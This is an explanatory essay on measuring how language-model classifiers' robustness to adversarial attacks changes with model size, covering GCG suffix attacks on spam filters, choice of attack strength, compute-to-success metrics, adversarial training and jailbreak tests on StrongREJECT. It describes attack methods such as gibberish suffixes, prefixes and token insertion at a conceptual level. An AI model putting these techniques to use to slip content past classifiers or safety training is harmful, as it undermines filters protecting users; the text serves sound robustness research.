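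Extrapolating the slopes to larger models is even riskier. On IMDB, the slope is about 1 for the largest Pythia models and falls by 0.42 for each tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, the slope would reach zero at around 3 trillion parameters, and extra compute would no longer help the attacker. The decline almost certainly levels off before then, but Pythia has no models large enough to show where.

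## How should attack strength be chosen and reported?

A test at a single attack strength measures only one point on each model's curve, so the gap between two models can look large or small depending on the strength chosen. Suppose that, at every strength, the odds of flipping an email's classification are four times as high for a small classifier as for a large one. The table shows the expected results of attacks at three strengths, with 500 emails for each model.

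| Attack | Small model | Large model | Gap in points | Gap ÷ its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 0.25% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 50% | 20% | 30 | 10.5 |
| Strong | 99% | 96% | 3 | 3.1 |

The weak attack makes both models look safe, the medium attack makes the large model look much safer than the smaller one, and the strong attack makes both look broken, even though the difference between the models is the same in all three rows.

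The weak and strong attacks have success rates so close to 0% or 100% that the difference between the models hardly shows. This saturation also makes the comparison less precise. The weak attack flips about five emails on the small model and one on the large, a gap that chance could easily produce. Plotting the logit of the success rate makes the three gaps equal, but it doesn't make the comparison more precise, and the logit is undefined at exactly 0% or 100%.

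For example, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked retrievers at two strengths. Retrievers score how well a passage matches a search query, and the attacks scrambled characters and words in an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. The weaker search tested 64 candidates per step for up to 128 steps. The stronger one tested 256 per step for up to 512 steps, which raised the maximum number of candidates 16-fold.

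| Retriever | Success, weaker search | Success, stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained against scrambling | 9.28% | 78.01% |

Tamber and colleagues conclude that weak attacks give a false sense of robustness. That is right about the level of protection, since the trained retriever seemed to resist nine attacks in ten under the weaker search, but most attacks succeeded under the stronger one. Measured in odds, however, the benefit of the training was greater under the stronger search. The odds of a successful attack were about 82 times as high against the ordinary retriever as against the trained one, compared with 25 times under the weaker search.

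The second ratio is very uncertain. All four percentages are consistent with a test set of 291 passages, which would mean that only one passage withstood the stronger search on the ordinary retriever. If two had withstood it, the ratio would have been about 41. The weaker search therefore gives the better estimate of how much the training helped, although the stronger search is better for judging how safe the trained retriever is.

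### Why the strength differs between tasks

To avoid saturation, Howe and colleagues ran GCG for ten iterations on some tasks and two on others. Comparisons between model sizes are fair within a task, where every model is attacked for the same number of iterations, but comparisons between tasks usually are not.

Suppose the attack succeeds on 40% of Spam examples after ten iterations and on 30% of Harmless examples after two. The Harmless classifier might be more fragile or less, because nobody knows how many examples would have flipped after ten. If the Harmless rate were 50%, the order would be clear, since eight more iterations could only add successes. (This assumes that an example counts as flipped from its first success onwards.)

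The sizes of drops are also hard to compare across tasks. A fall from 50% to 20% on one task and a fall from 99% to 96% on another can both reflect a roughly fourfold difference in odds. For the same reason, an average success rate over the six tasks would depend mostly on the chosen attack strengths.

Even within one task, a single attack strength may not suit every model size. On IMDB, ten GCG iterations flipped almost every review for the smallest Pythia model and fewer than 20% for the largest. If "almost every" means 99%, the odds of success differ about 400-fold between the two models. Success rates between 10% and 90% cover only an 81-fold range of odds, so no single number of iterations would keep both models in that range.

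An attack that flips every prediction gives no information about how model sizes differ in robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) appears to conflict with avoiding saturation, because it advises researchers to use the strongest attack they can and to add iterations until doubling the number no longer raises the success rate. That advice is mainly for people who claim that their defence for an image classifier is secure. One successful attack refutes such a claim, so a saturated success rate is a clear result in that setting.

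Measuring the whole curve serves both aims, because its middle shows how the models differ and its far end shows how much protection remains. In the study by Howe and colleagues, GCG's success was still rising at the longest runs, so it would fail the doubling test. Their results apply to attackers with limited compute and reveal little about the worst case.

### Choosing the strengths before the main run

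A researcher should first fix the threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a spam filter, the goals include whether flipping legitimate mail to spam counts as a success, and the capabilities include how many tokens the attacker may add and where. The threat model should not limit the number of iterations because, as Carlini and colleagues note, few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. The study therefore keeps suffix length fixed and varies the number of iterations.

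The next step is a pilot on the smallest, a middle and the largest model, using emails left out of the main test. The Spam task has 1,852 validation emails after filtering, so a main test of 500 leaves more than 1,300 for pilots. The middle size matters because its attack success rate can fall outside the range between the smallest and largest models' rates. Tamber and colleagues also ran their scrambling attack on three reward models, which score a chatbot's replies. It succeeded on 86.0% of examples with 1 billion parameters, 57.3% with 3 billion and 84.0% with 8 billion.

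An invented pilot with GCG on 100 emails might look like this:

| Iterations | 7.6 million parameters | 353.8 million | 11.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 11% | 3% |
| 8 | 76% | 36% | 15% |
| 32 | 94% | 78% | 45% |
| 128 | 99% | 95% | 83% |

Of these four strengths, only eight iterations keeps all three models between 10% and 90%. Those limits are a rule of thumb, but they are reasonable because estimates of the logit are less precise near 0% and 100%. For a given number of emails, the standard error of the logit is 1.7 times as large at 10% or 90% as at 50%, and 3.6 times as large at 2% or 98%.

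If the researcher records the classifier's label after every iteration, one run of 128 iterations also gives the results for all shorter runs. The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox evaluates attacks at every step by default. On the two-dollar-an-hour processor assumed earlier, this pilot would take about 22 hours and cost $45 for 200-token emails. The largest model accounts for nearly all of that time and cost.

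Before the main run, the researcher fixes the plan by writing down the main strength, any target success rates and the statistical test, ideally in a dated public document. The main run uses the full test set and all ten sizes. It should cover the whole range from one to 128 iterations, even though the researcher has already used the pilot to single out eight.

A full curve is necessary because two models' curves can cross, in which case the budget tested determines which model looks more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR to compare Qwen3-4B, a chatbot, with a version that had extra safety training. The ordinary version was more robust at small budgets, but the safety-trained version was more robust at larger ones. After ten steps, the attack's success rate was 98% against the ordinary version and 75% against the safety-trained version.

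### Compute to a target success rate

If an attack breaks one chatbot on the first attempt and another on the tenth, the attack success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both. The compute needed to reach a target success rate, such as compute to 50% risk, distinguishes the two and has no upper limit. Carlini and colleagues give similar advice for attacks that may change an image without limit. Such attacks should always succeed eventually, so the useful result is the size of the change needed.

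The success rate seldom equals the target exactly after a whole number of iterations, so Howe and colleagues interpolate. Their algorithm goes through the iterations in order until the success rate reaches the target. If the rate matches the target exactly, the algorithm returns that iteration. If the rate jumps past the target between iterations i − 1 and i, the algorithm assumes a straight line between the two:

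iterations to target = (i − 1) + (target − rate at i − 1) ÷ (rate at i − rate at i − 1)

Suppose the main run that follows the invented pilot has a target of 50%. Against the smallest model, GCG succeeds on 47% of emails after three iterations and 55% after four. The result is 3 + (50 − 47) ÷ (55 − 47), or about 3.4 iterations. The same calculation for the other models, and for a second target of 90%, gives:

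| Model | Iterations to 50% | FLOPs to 50% | Iterations to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 3.4 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 21 |
| 353.8 million | 11.7 | 2.2 × 10^14 | 73 |
| 11.6 billion | 37.5 | 2.3 × 10^16 | more than 128 |

The attacker needs 11 times as many iterations to flip half the emails on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the success rates after 128 iterations would look fairly similar, at about 99%, 95% and 82%. The gap in FLOPs is 17,000-fold, but a factor of 1,500 comes from running a larger model.

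How flipped emails are counted can change the result. GCG sometimes makes a suffix worse, so an email that flipped at iteration 5 may be classified correctly again at iteration 6. An attacker with a copy of the model would stop at the first success, so it is sensible to count an email as flipped from then on. If the researcher counts only the emails that are misclassified at each iteration, the curve can dip, and the algorithm may return a peak that occurred by chance.

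The second detail is that the published pseudocode sets the previous rate to zero before processing iteration 0. If iteration 0 includes GCG's arbitrary starting suffix, and that suffix already flips 3% of emails, a target of 2% gives −1 + 2/3, or about −0.3 iterations. Such a model should be listed as having reached the target at the start.

When the attack's success rate on a model stays below the target, Howe and colleagues' algorithm returns no value, and Ehghaghi and colleagues record the compute as infinite. Neither result should go into an average or a trend line as it is. Dropping these models removes the ones that resisted best, which hides any benefit of size. Recording infinity overstates the result, because a run of limited length can't show that the attack would never reach the target. It is more accurate to write "more than 128 iterations" and give the highest success rate reached,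 which is 82% for the largest model in the example.

A rank test can include a result of "more than 128", because it ranks above every value that was reached. Two models that both fail to reach the target count as tied. The median over three seeds is also still defined if two of them reach the target.

Recording failed attacks at the step limit makes the average number of steps to success too low, because those attacks would have needed more steps than the limit. Tamber and colleagues did this with a limit of 512 steps. Scrambling took an average of 198 steps on the 1-billion-parameter reward model and 347 on the 3-billion one, and failed on 14% and 43% of examples, respectively. If the failed attacks had all needed 1,024 steps, the averages would have been about 270 and 566, and the ratio between the models would have risen from 1.8 to 2.1. The median avoids this bias as long as more than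 half the attacks succeed.

Howe and colleagues use a target success rate of 2% when they compare attack compute with the compute spent on adversarial training, probably because the training had pushed success rates too low for a higher target. On 500 emails, 2% is only ten successful attacks. With an attack slope of 1, sampling error alone leaves the compute needed to reach 2% uncertain over a 3.4-fold range, compared with a 1.4-fold range for a target of 50%.

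The target also determines which emails the result describes. A 2% target depends on the most fragile emails, so it suits a spammer who sends a million emails and needs only a few to get through. An attacker who must get one particular message past the filter cares more about the compute needed to reach 50% or 90%. A good default is the target closest to 50% that every model seems likely to reach, based on the pilot, with a second target for the other kind of attacker.

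Ehghaghi and colleagues tested limits of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps and did not interpolate, so a model that passes 50% at the third step is recorded at the fourth. This rounding matters little for a 20-fold difference between models, but it could create or hide a 30% difference.

### How comparisons go wrong

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which AI system is safer, or which attack is better, rest on success rates that are not comparable. Their main example is attacks on chatbots, but comparisons of classifier sizes can also go wrong in several ways.

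Tuning the attack on a single model size can make other sizes look more robust than they are. Attacking small models takes little compute, so a researcher might try 20 combinations of settings on the smallest model and use the best one everywhere. The attack then fits the smallest model best, and the larger ones look too robust. To detect this, the researcher can repeat the tuning on the largest model and check whether the attack's success rate rises much more than it did on the smallest. Howe and colleagues used the same suffix length, number of candidates and shortlist size in all their GCG experiments, which rules out selective tuning. But 128 candidates may be enough for a small model and too few for a large one. Doubling the number on the smallest and largest models would test that.

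A related problem is harder to detect. When GCG fails on a large model, suffixes that flip the label may be rare, or they may be common and GCG may be bad at finding them. Several checks help to separate the two:

- **More search.** If doubling the iterations or trying new starting suffixes raises success much more on large models than on small ones, the original search was too short for the large ones. Carlini and colleagues say that at least ten random starting points have worked well in earlier studies.
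- **Random draws.** An attack that uses the gradient should rarely miss an email that random tokens flip. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison example by example, because averages can hide such misses.
- **Borrowed suffixes.** If suffixes found on a small classifier flip emails on a large one where direct search failed, the direct search missed suffixes that exist.
- **A planted weakness.** Carlini and colleagues suggest testing new attacks on models that are broken on purpose. A researcher could finetune a copy of each size so that one rare token always flips the label, then check whether GCG finds the token equally often at every size.

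The check with random draws can be slow. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand draws on about a hundred examples. With 300,000 draws and 200-token emails, the check would take about 15 minutes on the smallest Pythia classifier and 16 days on the largest, on the same rented processor. Caching would cut the 16 days to about one day.

None of these checks can prove that a model is robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) presents new attacks on thirteen published defences. The general lesson of this and similar work is that researchers should design attacks around the model or defence they are testing.

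Tokenizers cause a different kind of error, because GCG edits token numbers but a spammer can send only text, which the filter's tokenizer may split differently. For example, the last characters of the email and the first characters of the suffix may merge into one token. Some suffixes that succeed in the search therefore can't be sent. Earlier programs checked the suffix on its own, which misses merges at its edges. *AdversariaLLM* reports that in 3,000 GCG runs on chatbots, checking the whole conversation rejected 2% more candidates than existing checks, and 94% of runs contained at least one of these extra rejected candidates. Correcting this and other tokenization errors raised the success rate by up to 28% on some models.

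This error probably affects all Pythia sizes about equally, but the share of unusable suffixes could differ between Pythia and Qwen2.5. Researchers can correct it by turning each successful suffix back into text, tokenizing the complete prompt again, and counting the attack only if the label still flips.

Numerical precision can also vary with model size, because the largest models may fit on a processor only if the researcher stores their weights with fewer digits. *AdversariaLLM* makes users choose the storage format because it can affect robustness. If only the largest models use the shorter format, an apparent effect of size could partly be an effect of precision. Running one middle-sized model in both formats would show how much precision matters.

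Comparisons also fail when some models face more attacks than others. Suppose GCG flips nearly every email on the small models, so the researcher stops there. On the large models it flips only 20%, so the researcher adds BEAST and a second GCG run and reports the share of emails flipped by at least one of the three. If each attack flips 20% independently, the combined rate is 49%, and the large models look much weaker than they did under GCG alone. Readers often can't detect this error unless the number of attacks per model is reported.

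Every model should face the same set of attacks, and the report should give a rate for each attack as well as the combined rate. Carlini and colleagues recommend the combined rate because separate rates can leave the order of two models unclear. Ehghaghi and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B show the problem:

| Success within ten steps | Ordinary version | Safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
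| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

The safety-trained version is less robust to GCG than the ordinary version but more robust to the other two attacks. An attacker who tried all three would succeed on at least 98% of requests against the ordinary version and at least 83% against the safety-trained one. The rate for the safety-trained version could be as high as 100%, depending on whether the attacks fail on the same requests, so we can't tell from the separate rates which version is safer. A combined rate is meaningful only if all the attacks fit one threat model. GCG requires the model's weights, so a combined rate for an attacker without them would exclude it.

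A researcher may choose the attack strength after seeing the results. If the trend with model size looks clearest at 16 iterations, the researcher can easily find a reason to report 16. Testing for a trend at four strengths and reporting only the clearest can raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to as much as 20%, though the increase is probably smaller because the same models produce all four results. A trend that disappears at half or twice the reported strength is a warning sign. Howe and colleagues explain why their strengths differ between tasks, but they do not describe a pilot on separate examples. They do publish curves over many strengths, so readers can check whether a trend depends on the chosen strength.

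### A reporting checklist, filled in for one task

Carlini and colleagues warn that following their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation, and the same is true of the checklist here. The entries on the right continue the invented study of GCG on Spam.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker has the weights, adds ten tokens after the email and searches separately for each email. Errors in both directions count. |
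| Models | Ten Pythia sizes, three finetuning seeds each, all at the same numerical precision |
| Test examples | The same 500 validation emails for every model; clean accuracy 98% to 99% |
| Attack settings | 128 candidates per iteration, shortlists of 256 tokens, one starting suffix, the same at every size |
| How the settings were chosen | Taken from earlier work. Doubling the candidates raised success by 3 points on the smallest model and 4 on the largest. |
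| Pilot | 100 other emails, three sizes, 1 to 128 iterations |
| Plan fixed in advance | Main strength of eight iterations, targets of 50% and 90%, Kendall's rank test |
| Success at the main strength | 74%, 39% and 14% for the smallest, middle and largest pilot sizes; 95% intervals 70–78%, 35–43% and 11–17% |
| Full curve | Every iteration from 1 to 128, with emails counted from their first flip |
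| Compute to 50% | 3.4, 11.7 and 37.5 iterations, with FLOPs alongside |
| Compute to 90% | 21 and 73 iterations; not reached within 128 on the largest model, where success peaked at 82% |
| Search check | RandomToken flipped none of the emails that GCG missed on the smallest model and one on the largest. |
| Text check | 97% of successful suffixes still worked after conversion to text; only these count as successes. |
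| Other attacks | BEAST and RandomToken on all ten sizes, reported separately and combined |
| Changes to the plan | None |

The most useful supplement to such a table is a file listing, for each email, model and seed, the true label and the iteration at which the attack first flipped the classification. For 500 emails, ten sizes and three seeds, the file would have only 15,000 rows. Anyone could use it to redraw the curves, choose another attack strength or target, separate the results for spam and legitimate mail, or check whether the same emails resist attack on every model. Producing the file would cost about $1,300 in processor time at the rental price above, or roughly $80 with caching.

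## Does adversarial training change the effect of size?

Adversarial training continues a classifier's training on attacked examples with their correct labels. If a gibberish suffix makes a spam filter label the insurance email HAM, the developer adds the attacked text to the training data with the label SPAM. This can protect a classifier using much less compute than a larger model requires. In the intermediate version of their study, Howe and colleagues report that using a larger Pythia model cut GCG's success rate on film reviews from 99% to 15% at best. Adversarial training with less than 2% of pretraining compute cut it from 95% to 2%.

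A developer can use a larger model and also train it adversarially, so it matters whether adversarial training works better on larger models. On most measures it does, but the researchers trained large and small models on different schedules, which could account for much of the difference.

### The training procedure

Training starts from an ordinary finetuned classifier. Each round has three steps:

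1. Run GCG on 200 training examples and add the results to a pool, including the attacks that failed.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from the 20,000 clean training examples.
3. Train the classifier on those 1,000 examples.

In the first round, 200 of the 1,000 examples are attacked and 800 are clean. The number of attacked examples grows by 200 per round until it reaches 800 in the fourth, then stays at 800. From then on, the pool holds more examples than each round uses, so the sampling favours recent examples and those with a high loss. An example 140 places lower in the combined ranking is half as likely to enter the round.

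A classifier soon learns to resist a fixed attack, which then yields few useful examples. The researchers therefore made GCG stronger as training went on. In round r of R rounds:

GCG iterations = 8 + 56 × r/R

They set R to 8 for the model with about a billion parameters and scaled it inversely with model size, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 60, to use similar compute for every model. The table shows the results for three sizes. The last column assumes 200-token emails and 262NL FLOPs per GCG iteration.

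| Pythia classifier | Rounds | Attacked examples found | GCG iterations in round 5 | Compute for the whole run, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 60 | 12,000 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 908.8 million | 8 | 1,600 | 43 | 0.18% |
| 11.6 billion | 5 | 1,000 | 64 | 0.12% |

More than 98% of this compute goes into the search for attacks, because even eight GCG iterations on 200 examples take about 70 times the compute of training on 1,000. The limits on R also prevented equal use of compute. A full run on the largest model takes about 150 times as much compute as one on the smallest.

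### How much the models improve

On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training. On Spam, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded on about 50% of emails before adversarial training and fewer than 10% after. At an attack slope of 1, the attacker would need at least nine times the compute to return to 50%. The true factor is probably larger, because the intermediate version reports that adversarial training also flattened the slope on Spam. At a slope of 0.5, the factor would be at least 81.

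Under GCG training, the classifiers' accuracy on clean examples stayed the same or rose, so they did not become robust by simply giving every email the same label.

Larger models needed fewer examples to become robust. In the intermediate version, before adversarial training, 12-iteration GCG succeeded on more than half of the emails against all but one of the Spam classifiers, and on more than 75% against the three smallest. After five rounds of training, it succeeded on less than 10% at every size, and on 1% or less against the three largest. However, each round takes more compute on a larger model, so the larger models used more FLOPs to become robust.

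The schedule may explain part of this advantage in examples. By the fifth round, the smallest model had trained only on attacks of up to 13 iterations, while a model with a five-round schedule had trained on attacks of up to 64. The large models therefore trained on fewer but stronger attacks than a small model would in the same number of rounds. Attacks on the large models also had a lower success rate at the start.

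Howe and colleagues compared models after adversarial training that used the same fraction of each model's pretraining compute. The larger models' advantage in robustness mostly predated this training. All the Pythia models improved at similar rates, so the gap between larger and smaller ones didn't widen. The Qwen2.5 models also improved at similar rates, with smaller gaps between sizes.

### Attacks the classifier has not trained on

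An attacker can search for longer than the developer did during adversarial training. The researchers therefore attacked the models with 128 iterations of GCG, twice as many as the strongest attack used in training. Models of every size had become more robust to this longer attack.

Training against GCG also gave Qwen2.5 classifiers some protection against BEAST. This is encouraging because a classifier could learn to resist GCG by spotting gibberish, while BEAST's tokens are often hard to detect by their strangeness. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and BEAST raised the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in only two of the 21 texts checked. However, BEAST was run with weak settings, so this was a mild test of the classifiers' resistance to it.

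The defence worked less well when the attacker moved the tokens. The attacker inserted them 90% of the way through the text, so in a 150-token email about 15 tokens came after them. In the intermediate version, larger Pythia models steadily became more robust to this attack as they trained against suffixes, while the smallest Spam model stopped improving and the smallest IMDB model got worse. The final version adds that the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained protection on Spam but not on Harmless.

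Late insertion is the clearest case in which adversarial training increases the advantage of larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more useful representations, while small ones may learn something closer to a rule about the last ten tokens.

The protection did not carry over to attacks that put the tokens at the front of the text. This result comes from a single random seed, but it has a plausible explanation. A suffix cannot alter the vectors that the model has already computed for the email, so a classifier can learn to rely on those vectors and give less weight to what follows. That would not help against a prefix, which can alter every vector after it. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models. Whatever the cause, an attacker who can choose where to put the tokens could avoid a defence trained only on suffixes.

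### Why the RandomToken result reversed

Howe and colleagues also trained classifiers against RandomToken and then attacked them with GCG. In the first version of the study, only the larger models became more robust to GCG within ten rounds. The intermediate and final versions instead report that smaller models benefited more.

The first and final versions differ in almost every setting that could matter:

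| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training examples | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Examples trained on per round | all clean and attacked examples so far | 1,000, of which up to 800 attacked |
| RandomToken iterations in training | 10, according to a figure caption | 1,024, rising to 2,048 |
| Rounds | 10 at every size | 5 for the largest model, 250 for the smallest |
| GCG iterations in the test | 10 | 128 |
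| Test examples | 200 | 500 |

Saturation could have produced the earlier result even if adversarial training helps models of different sizes equally. Suppose training divides the odds of a successful attack by ten for both a small and a large model. If the attack first succeeded on 99% of examples against the small model and 50% against the large one, the rates would fall to 91% and 9%, and the large model would appear to benefit far more.

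The same argument does not explain the later result. A 128-iteration attack pushes the attack success rate on small undefended models even closer to 100%, which should make their gains harder to see, yet they still gained more than large models. The later result is therefore more likely to reflect a real difference in what the models learned. But small models also had up to 50 times as many rounds of training, so the result does not show that they learn more from the same number of examples.

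The explanation in the final version is that small models identify attacks by simple cues. If so, seeing many emails with odd endings would be enough to help a small model, while a large one would need more sophisticated attacks. This explanation fits the later result but not the earlier one, and no experiment in the study tests it separately.

The effect isn't large enough in either direction for a developer to rely on. In the intermediate version, which covered two tasks, GCG still succeeded at least half the time against all but one of the models trained on RandomToken. The researchers leave open whether random tokens make poor training data because they are a different kind of attack or because they are a weak one.

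### The balance between attack and defence

To compare the two sides' spending, Howe and colleagues plotted adversarial training compute on the horizontal axis and the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate on the vertical axis. Both are fractions of pretraining compute on logarithmic scales, and each model traces a curve as its training goes on. If the slope of the curve is s, then:

ten times the defence compute → 10^s times the attack compute

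At a slope of 1, the attacker has to match every proportional increase in the developer's spending. At a slope of 0.5, a developer who spends ten times as much forces the attacker to spend only 3.2 times as much, and must spend a hundred times as much to force a tenfold increase. A slope below 1 therefore favours the attacker in the long run, even if the attacker's spending keeps rising.

The final version concludes that attack compute outpaces adversarial training at all the sizes studied. Results in the intermediate version, which used a target of 5%, were more mixed. Slopes were below 1 on IMDB, but on Spam they were close to 1 for smaller models and possibly lower for larger ones.

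The slope measures relative growth in compute, not the starting amounts. On 200-token emails, the full five-round training of a large model takes as much compute as about 325 attacks of 128 iterations. The developer does this training only once, but the attacker has to run a new attack for each email. An attacker who uses only enough compute for a 2% success rate must attack about 50 emails for each one that gets through.

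Larger models might favour the defender. Their curves are higher, which means that when the defender spends the same fraction of compute on a larger model, the attacker needs to spend a larger fraction. A developer can therefore benefit from moving to a larger model even if every curve has a slope below 1.

Suppose the slope is 0.5 at every model size and the curve rises by a factor of two with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If the developer keeps the same model and uses ten times as much compute for adversarial training, attacks need 3.2 times as much compute. If the developer uses ten times as much for both pretraining and adversarial training, attacks need 20 times as much, with a factor of ten from the larger model and a factor of two from the higher curve. The compute needed for attack then grows faster than the compute needed for defence, so Howe and colleagues suggest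 that defenders might gain the advantage in the long run.

The schedule weakens this argument too. At 0.1% of pretraining compute, the smallest model is training against attacks of about 20 iterations, while a model on the five-round schedule is training against attacks of nearly 60. The large models' curves could be higher partly because those models trained on stronger attacks. The small models had more attacked examples to train on by then, roughly 2,500 against 900, which would favor the small models instead.

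The 2% target adds a lot of noise, because only ten of the 500 test examples determine each point. If the attack slope is 0.5, sampling error leaves a more than elevenfold range of uncertainty in the compute at each point. If the attack slope is 1 and two checkpoints with a tenfold difference in defence compute are tested on separate test sets, the slope between their points would be uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, so a measured value of 0.7 would be compatible with parity. Testing every checkpoint on the same 500 examples reduces this error, and fitting a curve through many checkpoints reduces it further.

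### A reanalysis of the defence costs

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, Canale (2026) used the study's public data to examine how much defence compute a model of a given size needs to reach a fixed level of robustness. Canale registered the analysis plan and decision rule before examining the results, which limits the scope for choosing a favourable method afterwards.

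The data cover eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two seeds per size on Spam. For each of the 16 runs, Canale found the cumulative compute at which the success rate of 128-iteration GCG first fell to 10% or less. It had to stay there at the next tested checkpoint, and accuracy on clean text had to remain within two points of its starting value. Because the researchers had tested the models only every few rounds, each cost is known only to lie between two checkpoints, and the statistical fit takes this into account. The result is:

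defence compute ∝ N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78

A model ten times as large needs about four times as much defence compute. Defence compute falls from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest of the eight models to 0.03% for the largest. The number of training examples falls with model size N as N^(−0.42).

This does not contradict the slopes below 1 in the attack-defence plot, which describe what happens when the attacker and defender both use more compute on one model. Canale fixes the attack at 128 iterations, which is the same fraction of pretraining compute at every Pythia size. It then measures how far along its curve each model must go to withstand that attack, and models with higher curves reach that point sooner.

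The estimate is stable under the alternatives in the registered plan. Targets of 5% and 20% give exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, weaker test attacks give 0.50, and counting only non-embedding parameters gives 0.45. The other tasks also give values below 1:

| Task | Sizes | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| IMDB | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| PasswordMatch | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
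| WordLength | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

WordLength is undecided under Canale's rule when the interval is made stricter to account for testing several tasks and recipes. Models trained against RandomToken have no exponent because none of them reduced GCG's success rate to 10%. Their lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

The result is stable across these choices, but Canale points out that the training schedule probably lowered the exponent. Small models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated their costs.

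The published schedule allows a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. Suppose size made no difference, and every model reached the target at the same stage of its schedule, for instance when GCG got to 30 iterations. Small models would still appear to need more training, because they take up to 60 rounds to get through a schedule that large ones finish in five. Fitting a line to the training compute implied by this rule gives an exponent of about 0.5 for all eight sizes, and about 0.4 without the smallest. All four of Canale's estimates are close to these values, including the one for WordLength, where undefended models showed no benefit from size.

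The compute figures support the same conclusion. On 200-token emails, 0.3% of pretraining compute is enough for about 26 rounds of adversarial training on the smallest model, and 0.03% is enough for about two rounds on the model with 2.6 billion parameters. In both cases, GCG had reached roughly 30 iterations in training.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds. If only the stage of the schedule mattered, the exponent among them would be 1. Canale's estimate is 0.25, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87 that narrowly excludes 1. Among small models, greater size therefore probably makes adversarial training more efficient. But these four sizes cover only a 16-fold range, and the exponent of 0.60 is not a reliable forecast for larger models or other recipes. There is also weak evidence (p = 0.06) that the compute needed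 rises more steeply towards the top of the range.

### Safety training and StrongREJECT

Howe and colleagues ran one test on chatbots, using GCG to attack Qwen2.5-Instruct models on StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests such as how to file a fake insurance claim. Larger models refused more often both before and after the attack, and the trend was steadier than on most classification tasks.

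The researchers attribute this to the Instruct models' safety training, which the undefended classifiers lacked. If they are right, size helps more reliably once a model has had some safety training, which would match the pattern seen with adversarial training.

The direction of the result holds up in separate work. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that GCG succeeded less often on larger Qwen2.5-Instruct models. Their results for successive training stages of Tulu 3 bear on the explanation:

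| Success within ten steps | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first stage | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After the second stage | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After the third stage | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The first stage, in which the model learns from example answers, made the model much more robust at a fixed size. This supports the idea that training can matter more than parameter count. The later stages undid part of the gain, so more training of this kind does not always increase robustness. If Alibaba's training stages affected small and large Qwen2.5 models differently, a trend across sizes could reflect those differences as well as size.

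Other findings count against a simple link between safety training and a benefit from size. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were more robust on Harmless without being trained to refuse requests. The reward models that Tamber and colleagues tested started from instruction-trained Llama models, yet the middle size was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted whole sentences succeeded more often as size increased. Canale also cites HarmBench results in which robustness to jailbreaks was unrelated to size within model families between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

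The safety-training explanation is plausible, but StrongREJECT cannot confirm it because every model it compared had received safety training. The chatbot test also differs from the classification tasks in its prompts, measure of success and attacker's goal, and any of these differences could have made the trend steadier.
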